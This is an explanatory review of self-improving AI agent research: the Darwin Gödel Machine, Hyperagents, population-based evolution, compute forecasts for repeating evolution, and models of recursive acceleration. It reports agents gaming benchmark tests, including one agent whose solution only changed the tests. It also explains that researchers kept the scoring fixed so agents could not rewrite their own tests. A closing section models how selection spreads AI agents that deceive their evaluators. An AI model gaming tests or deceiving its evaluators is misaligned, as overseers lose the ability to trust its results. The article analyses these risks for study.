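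In one run, the agents developed an editor that could show selected lines and replace specific text. They also began making several attempts at a task and using another model to choose the best. Changes like these affect the agent's tools, prompts and workflow, while the language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code and train new models, but they left that for later work because of the computing it would need.

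The design relies on the assumption that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a programming task.

### Did self-improvement help?

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

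They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the original agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always build on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

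Without an archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad change held back every later version. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. A search that built only on the best agent so far would probably have missed these stepping stones.

The evidence for self-improvement is the difference between the first two rows. Even when the original agent made all the changes, SWE-bench performance rose by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full gain. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points and raised the share of children that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there wasn't a lucky run.

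The SWE-bench scores call for some caution because researchers have since found serious faults in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The Decoder reported this in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark as flawed on its September 2026 page about it. The original agent and its descendants used the same model, so memorised answers can't easily explain the whole gain. But the scores are a poor measure of how well the agents would do new programming work, and agents can also raise their scores by gaming the tests.

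Transfer to other tasks and models is better evidence that the changes were useful. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SWE-bench agent's language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with the same model solved 19.0%. The Polyglot agent kept little of its advantage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% on Polyglot against 35.6% for the original agent.

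### Learning from the rest of the population

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents mainly by their own scores, which can be a poor guide to how good their descendants will be. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants score 43%, 44% and 46%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants score 46%, 50% and 53%. A is better at programming, but B has been more useful to the search because it has produced better descendants.

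The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this mismatch by estimating a lineage's promise from the performance of an agent and its descendants. It takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the machine's measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. A simple average across each lineage gives 44.5% for A's and 46% for B's, so it would favour B.

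Even with better parents, each branch has to make its own discoveries. If one branch invents a good editing tool, the others can't use it unless they invent it too. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents don't have to share this limitation of biological inheritance. Its method selects two parents at a time. Each parent then modifies its own code using both agents' past code changes and, for each agent, the record of a task it failed to solve.

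To choose the parents, the program gives each agent a score:

score = performance × √novelty

Each agent's score is its performance multiplied by the square root of its novelty, which is high when the agent solves a different set of tasks from the agents most similar to it. An agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one with a performance of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.16. The weaker agent ranks higher because it can solve tasks that similar agents can't. The square root keeps novelty from counting too much.

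Weng and colleagues compared group evolution with their own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same language models and about the same number of evolved agents. Group evolution scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Both methods switched to a stronger model partway through, so group evolution's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench isn't all due to the agents' changes. The difference between the methods is more informative because both used the stronger model for the same share of the run.

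Sharing between two parents still leaves most of the population's experience unused. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the agents in one run of group evolution had together solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best single agent. Their method, Population-Centered Evolution, compares the records of all the agents that tried a task before changing the selected parent.

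In one SWE-bench task, 17 agents had produced six correct solutions, ten empty ones and one that changed only the tests. The method that used a single parent's record produced a suggestion to add instructions for checking the work. Comparing all 17 records showed that more retries hadn't reliably prevented empty solutions, which led to the discovery that an agent could finish without any check that it had changed the code. The child agent then got a check for empty solutions and a limited number of attempts to repair them.

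With the same models and starting agent, Population-Centered Evolution scored 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% on Polyglot, 3.2 and 5.9 points higher than group evolution. It also used 36% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot. The SWE-bench lead is about six tasks, and Yan and colleagues ran each method only twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On both benchmarks, however, Population-Centered Evolution's worst run produced a better agent than group evolution's best run, judged by the scores used during the search.

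### Hyperagents

These methods work on programming, where the skills an agent uses to solve tasks can also help it improve its own code. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for proposing improvements, which people designed for programming tasks.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own code. The first task agent sends the problem to a language model and returns the answer. The first meta agent has access to the code, earlier results and the number of rounds left, and its instruction is to modify any part of the code.

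The experiments covered four kinds of task:

- **Programming:** the Polyglot exercises.
- **Paper review:** predicting whether a machine learning conference accepted or rejected a paper.
- **Reward design:** writing a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on walking forward, but the final test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible.
- **Mathematics grading:** giving Olympiad solutions the same marks as human experts. Zhang and colleagues kept this task for testing whether the ability to improve agents would transfer.

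The researchers ran each method five times and report the median result. In programming, the score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. This gain is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though hyperagents were not designed specifically for programming.

A single run optimised for both paper review and reward design. The next table gives median scores on test tasks that the agents hadn't seen, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

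| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

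The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than it looks. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early improvement was learning to do so. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent with no judgement can score about 0.5 once its answers are readable. The 0.710 is better compared with that 0.5, and with the 0.630 scored by an existing AI reviewer that people had designed.

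Hyperagents also had higher medians than the hand-customised version of the Darwin Gödel Machine for these tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results therefore support the claim that an editable meta agent can replace this hand-customisation, but not that it does better. In the robot task, hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised system often ended up with rewards that made it stand tall.

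The differences from the versions with a fixed meta agent and with no archive were significant on both tasks. Formatting probably matters here too, because a median of zero in paper review suggests that most runs of these versions never learned to give a usable answer. So changing the meta agent and keeping an archive clearly helped the system get started, but these scores are weaker evidence of how much they improved its judgement of papers.

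### Can an agent get better at improving agents?

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They used hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs to produce mathematics graders. They kept the meta agent fixed during this test, so any gain had to come from what it had already learned. They measured how much the test score improved after 50 rounds.

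They chose which hyperagents to transfer by looking at their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. For each candidate, they averaged

(descendant's score − candidate's score) × 0.6^(generations between them)

Suppose a candidate scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and its grandchild scores 0.70. The three terms are 0.060, −0.030 and 0.072, for an average of 0.034. An agent that scores 0.70 and whose descendants also score 0.70 would get zero, so it would rank below the first candidate despite being a better reviewer.

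Transferring different parts of the hyperagent showed where the benefit came from:

| What was transferred | Median improvement in mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Meta agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine produced no improvement on this test. The 0.63 result is the strongest evidence in the study that a system can learn a general skill of improving agents. The graders had also started at zero because of formatting, so some of the 0.63 again comes from producing usable answers. But the initial meta agent had the same chance to fix the format and usually failed to do so in 50 rounds.

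The code the hyperagents wrote for themselves suggests what this skill consists of. They added a record of scores across versions, a check for graders or reviewers that nearly always gave the same answer, and a file of notes for later rounds. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was more balanced. According to another, version 66 had gone too far the other way and accepted 94% of them. The next change set clearer grounds for rejection. Such notes and records are useful for almost any task, which would explain why they transferred.

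The advantage became much smaller with more time. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, letting the meta agents keep changing. Runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs that began with the initial agent reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The earlier experience seems to have given the system a head start, but there's little evidence that it raised the level it could eventually reach.

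The system could still improve on a good existing solution. Starting with a grader that people had designed, it raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly by making the grader give partial credit more often.

### The parts that agents still don't control

Hyperagents can't change their language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they can't change how the program chooses parents either. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed to make the runs comparable and to prevent agents from rewriting their own tests. The researchers also ran the generated code in isolated environments.

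They did try making parent selection editable in a separate experiment. The hand-written rule gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1/(1 + working children)

The midpoint is the average of the three highest scores. Dividing each weight by the total gives the chance of being chosen. Here is the result for four agents with invented scores, where the midpoint is 0.40:

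| Agent | Score | Working children | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 16% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 56% |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 15% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 13% |

The best agent, A, has already had four children, so the program is more likely to try B. Even D has a reasonable chance.

When the hyperagents could edit the selection rule, they soon replaced the random choice they started with. In every run, they arrived at versions of a well-known method that adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. The average test score over paper review and reward design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, but there was no sign that the agents could design a better search than people had.

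Surveys trace these systems from the Gödel machine through the Darwin Gödel Machine to agents that can edit more of their own machinery. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also includes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a software problem instead of between rounds of testing. In their review of earlier work, Yu and colleagues call Hyperagents and a related system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended". That is too strong for Hyperagents, since people still supply the tasks and decide what counts as success. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reported that self-training loops tend to collapse unless the reward is tied to something outside the loop, which the fixed tests provide here.

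Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about their own system, writing that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and that generating new tasks as the agents improve might prolong progress. The amount of computing per round can also vary, because an evolved agent can call the language model more often than its ancestors did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using more computing for each answer, and finding out how much would require comparing agents given equal amounts of computing.

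## Could these methods lead to highly general intelligence?

Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds. Natural evolution has gone on for billions of years and produced people, who can do mathematics and build aircraft even though selection never rewarded their ancestors for either. The hope that artificial evolution could lead to general intelligence comes mainly from this example.

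### The case for

Jeff Clune, who helped invent MAP-Elites, made the best-known version of the argument in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). He writes that evolution is the only approach we can be certain will work, because it already has. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. His incomplete list has more than 50 building blocks. Combining them all into one machine would then be hard, because the parts interact unpredictably and science mostly rewards small teams for separate papers.

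Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of this as possible by itself. It would have to learn three things:

- **Architectures**, the ways of wiring a network. NEAT was an early attempt.
- **Learning algorithms**, the rules by which a network learns from experience. AdA is a partial example, since it learned new tasks without changing its weights.
- **Environments** to learn in. POET was his group's first step here, and he considers this part the hardest.

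Clune also argues from the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to write programs that could see, then designed feature detectors by hand and let the computer learn how to use them. From about 2012, they let it learn the whole system, which worked better. He expects learning to replace hand design of machine learning methods too. He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but was very unsure.

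Developments since then fit neither path well. People designed the networks behind today's leading models, but instead of building each ability separately, they trained a single network that learned most of them from human text and images. This supports Clune's point that learning replaces hand design, but gives little support to his prediction that an algorithm starting from scratch would reach general intelligence first.

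Hughes and colleagues make a different argument, about superhuman intelligence. A superhuman system could by definition do many things better than any person, so it would have to keep making discoveries that are new to us. A fixed dataset can't provide these forever, because an observer who has learned everything in it will find nothing new. They conclude that the system will eventually have to propose its own explanations, test them against evidence and improve them. In their view, AlphaGo was open-ended but narrow, and the foundation models of 2024 were general but not open-ended, so the obvious step is to combine open-endedness with generality.

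The argument is convincing about what a superhuman system would have to do, but it doesn't establish how to train one. A scientist learns from a finite number of books and then makes discoveries by running experiments. A model trained mostly on fixed data might likewise go on to do research, without a population or selection. Hughes and colleagues don't require open-ended systems to be evolutionary either.

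Some people are now building companies around this idea. In 2026, the founders of Recursive called open-ended self-improvement the fastest path to superintelligence. Sakana AI, which took part in the Picbreeder experiment, has a laboratory devoted to self-improvement. Their commitment shows that experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but it isn't independent evidence that the idea will work, since they have a stake in its success.

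### Does our own existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Evolution shows that general intelligence is possible. But as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, however rarely intelligence evolves, we would find ourselves on a planet where it did. This is a problem for the common inference that general intelligence can't be very hard to produce if a blind process managed it.

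Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and we are choosing between two theories:

| | Intelligence is easy to evolve | Intelligence is hard to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce an intelligent species | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that find they have evolved | 100% | 100% |

An outsider who visited a randomly chosen planet and found intelligence there would have strong evidence for the first theory. But we are observing our own planet, and under either theory, any species that asks whether intelligence evolved on its own planet will find that it did.

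How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of their kind, so our existence doesn't change the odds between the theories. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that we should favour theories on which more observers exist, which makes the first theory 1,000 times more likely than before. That would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it would also require anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that counts without the Self-Indication Assumption.

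Such evidence has to come from things that didn't need to happen for us to exist. Their example is echolocation. People could have evolved without bats, so if echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth raises the odds of the second possibility over the first by a factor of 100.

Animal intelligence provides similar evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If these abilities evolved several times from such a simple start, they probably weren't extraordinarily hard to evolve.

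This evidence has gaps. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't develop into a general reasoner. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so evolving the first nervous system could still have taken enormous luck. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

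The timing of evolution adds another clue. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On a simple model, the chance of completing n hard steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth was habitable for about 4.4 billion years before people appeared and probably has another 1.1 billion left. So of all the planets that complete the steps before time runs out, the share that finish as early as Earth did is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ:

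| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

Our path therefore probably included only a few hard steps, and the model makes it very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each was. A step with a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring would leave the same record as one with a one-in-ten chance. The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that if it usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared much earlier.

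The early steps in evolution matter least for AI, because building a computer doesn't require evolving living cells. The later steps, from simple nervous systems to flexible learning, matter more. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes it less likely that these steps are extremely difficult, but we can't infer from it how much computing the search would take.

### How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

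Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation that all animal brains have done since the first neurons. She multiplied the time they have existed by the rate at which all of them together compute:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 operations per second = 10^41 operations

As of September 2025, the highest published estimate for the size of an AI training run was about 5 × 10^26 operations. Evolution's total is 2 × 10^14 times as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, closing the gap would take log(2 × 10^14)/log 5, or about 20 years, and at fourfold growth about 24. If either starting number is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer changes by only a year or two.

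The larger uncertainty is how much computation a neuron does. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each and multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any moment. Running them for a billion years gives very different totals for different models of a neuron:

| Estimate | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations | Years at fivefold growth |
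|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | – | 10^41 | 20 |
| Neurons modelled in groups | 1 | 3 × 10^41 | 21 |
| Simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 | 25 |
| Realistic electrical activity | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 | 30 |
| Neurons modelled in many parts | 12 billion | 4 × 10^51 | 36 |

(Shulman and Bostrom's stated range starts about 1,000 times lower than their own inputs imply.)

The last column makes the gap look easier to close than it is, because fivefold growth can't continue for 20 years. Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, better hardware would provide a factor of about 1,000 in 20 years, and the remaining factor of 10^11 would have to come from more machines and longer runs. If today's largest run cost only $1,000, a run 10^11 times as large would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. Even if chips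 improve much faster than Shulman and Bostrom reported, nobody will be able to pay for a full repeat of evolution within 20 years.

Engineers might need far less computation, because natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also required more energy and a longer childhood, so selection often worked against it. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the failure of one mutation to avoid similar ones. An engineer could avoid these problems and select for intelligence with tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of ten orders of magnitude would cut Cotra's 20 years to six.

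The computation needed might also be higher than Cotra's estimate, because a computer would have to simulate an environment as well as the brains, whereas animals evolved in the physical world. Sempere (2022) argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that leaving this out could make her estimate too low by many orders of magnitude. Using real robots would avoid the simulation, but they operate in real time, so repeating important parts of evolution could take millions of years. If intelligence evolved on Earth through unusual luck, engineers might also have to run many copies of evolution before one succeeded. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt allow up to six orders of magnitude for this effect, which would add about nine years if computation grew fivefold a year.

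Cotra treated her figure as an upper bound and expected the true requirement to be much lower, but Sempere's objection shows that the bound isn't secure. The figure was only one of six biological comparisons in her report. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the report's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", and puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Those earlier dates reflect the progress of foundation models, which use far less than the total computation attributed to evolution.

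### Why evolution from scratch is unlikely to get there first

Gradient descent on human data has needed far less computing than pretraining by selection, and it has produced more general agents than training from scratch in generated worlds. A language model starts with knowledge that people took thousands of years to collect, and a system evolved from scratch would need some substitute for it.

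Supporters can reply that this advantage is temporary. Hughes and colleagues expect good text and images to run out, and human data is least useful for finding things nobody has discovered yet. These are reasons to add search to a trained model, but not to do without the model.

Evaluating candidates is another difficulty, because nobody has a quick, reliable test of general intelligence. Natural evolution didn't need one, since creatures that coped with the world left more descendants. A rich artificial world might also make a test unnecessary, but it would select for survival, and most successful species aren't intelligent. If designers use intelligence tests instead, selection will favour anything that raises the scores, including tricks that don't require general intelligence.

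Existing systems also have a discouraging record: artificial worlds, the original POET and self-play all eventually levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau to its limited tasks and network size. If they are right, a larger system would progress for longer before levelling off, just as Enhanced POET outlasted the original. But each such success has only delayed the plateau, and nobody has yet shown a system that removes its own limits as it reaches them.

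### Foundation models as a source of variation and judgement

These objections are weaker against a combination of the two approaches. Hughes and colleagues point out that a foundation model can take the place of both random mutation and natural selection. It can propose changes to almost anything people can write down and, as in OMNI, judge which results are interesting enough to develop.

This removes some of the worst sources of waste on Shulman and Bostrom's list. A model that has read millions of programs rarely repeats an edit that always breaks them, and it can infer from one failure that similar changes will probably fail. The example of the function with five bugs showed how much waste this can avoid.

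Natural evolution also gives the mixture less support than it seems to. Our existence shows that blind variation and selection can produce general intelligence given enough time, but not that a few thousand edits by a language model can. The argument for the mixture has to rest on its own results, which are good but narrow: better matrix multiplication, better coding agents and new mathematical constructions.

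The model's judgement may also become the new limit on the search, as it did when models played Picbreeder. A search guided by human taste could be good at finding things people would have found eventually, but miss the strange intermediate steps that no person would have kept.

If such a system did reach highly general intelligence, much of its ability would come from pretraining, given how well simple repeated sampling did without elaborate evolutionary search. Search can still add discoveries that weren't in the training data, because an evaluator or an experiment supplies new information. Search is therefore a plausible part of a path to more general AI, though it is much less plausible that it would be enough on its own.

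### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Self-improvement could still matter a great deal if each improvement made the next one easier to find. For example, AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training left Google with more computing power to build the next model. Many technologies have feedback of this kind, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough to make the acceleration of AI progress self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computers.

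In their model, the loop has three links:

1. **Research effort improves algorithms.** An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same level of ability with less computing. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency.
2. **Better algorithms produce more capable models.** A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
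3. **More capable models add to research effort.** Nobody has measured this link well.

The loop sustains itself if each 1% gain in efficiency leads to at least another 1% gain. For that to happen, 0.065 points have to add 1% to research effort, so a whole point has to add about 15%.

For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A 1% gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of only about 0.6%, so the effect would fade unless people kept adding researchers and computers. To reach the threshold,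 productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

Both numbers are unreliable. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and a survey of technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Researchers' work is also only one input to research, so even a true fourfold gain in their work would raise total research effort less than fourfold. This suggests that the real figure is below 9%.

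However, the threshold could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of training, become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. The benefit per point has probably grown recently too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. So the calculation gives only weak reason to think that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over this period. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

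The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a separate model that progress can be fast without self-amplification, for instance because researchers were already very productive. A loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can cross the threshold for self-amplification even when no single laboratory has.

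A loop can also stall after it starts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second process's use tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55, and cutting it a hundredfold reduces the total to 50.5. The total stays above 50 until someone improves the first process. Experiments could be a similar bottleneck, since they, rather than final training runs, used about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024. Some better algorithms also help only in very large models, so a shortage of computers could delay their benefits. Opposition to new data centres makes a shortage more likely, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

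The evidence on how much AI currently contributes to research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. A more open test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions, though the test was hard because the starting point was already highly optimised.

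*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Automated search can find many easy improvements quickly and then slow down, which fits the tendency of evolutionary coding agents to make their large gains early.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce general intelligence. An AI system could keep getting better at making training more efficient, and at other work that a program can check, while improving less at work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. Such a system might solve old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. They add that a narrow system could still happen to discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights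 while people use them.

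## What does selection produce that its designers did not ask for?

A system that gets better at work a program can check may also get better at things nobody meant to reward. Selection spreads any inherited trait whose carriers leave more descendants. Suppose half the agents in a population deceive the people who evaluate them, and each deceiver leaves 1.2 times as many descendants as an honest agent. After one generation, deceivers make up 1.2/2.2 of the population, or about 55%. After ten, they outnumber honest agents by 1.2^10 to 1, or about 6.2 to 1, so their share is 86%.

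### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the change in any trait from one generation to the next. Let z be an agent's value for the trait, f its number of descendants, and z′ the average value among those descendants. A bar marks a population average.

change in z̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + average of (z′ − z), counting each parent in proportion to its descendants

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in two steps. Selection first multiplies each agent's share of the population by f/f̄. This changes the average trait from z̄ to the average of f × z divided by f̄, and the first term is the difference between these two averages. Copying then changes each parent's z to z′, which adds the second term.

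In the example, z is 1 for a deceiver and 0 for an honest agent. The average of f × z is 0.6, f̄ is 1.1 and z̄ is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045, which is the rise in the share of deceivers from 50% to 54.5%. The second term is zero because every descendant has the same z as its parent.

Now suppose one in ten of the deceivers' descendants is honest. The second term becomes −0.1 × 0.545, or −0.055, which outweighs the gain from selection. The deceivers' share falls to 49.1% and keeps falling until the two terms cancel, at 40%. If more than one in six were honest, deception would die out, because a deceiver would leave fewer deceiving descendants than an honest agent leaves honest ones.

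The equation describes how a trait changes across generations, but it doesn't explain why deceivers leave more descendants. The covariance also doesn't show that a trait causes agents to leave more descendants, because a useless trait can spread when the agents that have it also have a useful one.

If the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the first term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.109. With copying errors, average fitness can fall.

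Errors can even make the highest fitness a losing position. On a tall but narrow peak of fitness, most mutated offspring fall off the sides. In a simple model with two inherited traits that Harris works out, a population's long-run growth per generation is

height of the peak × 2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. A narrow peak with a height of 1.5 and ν = 2.25 gives 0.375. A broader one with a height of only 1.0 and ν = 0.5 gives 0.5, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

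### When programs design their successors

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, adapts this theory to AI systems that design their own successors. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but a program might design a successor very unlike itself. He therefore models descent as an endlessly branching tree that never returns to an earlier program. People control fitness, which is the amount of computing they give to a program's descendants, but not which successors a program designs.

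Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs exactly one successor, half as fit as itself, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness falls towards zero. Harris grants that it seems odd for an AI system to design worse versions of itself, but a temporary fall might be necessary for later success.

In the long run, a program's own fitness matters less than the growth of its lineage. Suppose the founder of lineage A has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have 1.0, while the founder of lineage B has 0.8 and all its descendants have 1.1.

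| Generations | Size of lineage A | Size of lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Harris calls the long-run growth per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by its descendants.

To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition he calls locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which can produce only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach.

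The proof compares good programs with all others. For example, if η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2, a program counts as good if it is locked and its fitness is above 1.9. Unlocked programs can also have a fitness above 1.9, but at least a tenth of their offspring become good, so the part that stays outside the good group grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. Everything else outside the group grows by a factor of at most 1.9. A good program with a fitness of 1.95 therefore gains on all of them in every generation. The gain can be slow, since this margin guarantees only a 13-fold advantage after 100 generations.

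Evolutionary algorithms already use weaker forms of the same safeguard. Elitism copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, and Zhang and colleagues kept every working agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive as a possible parent. In Harris's version, locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population, so almost every program still running has stopped designing anything new.

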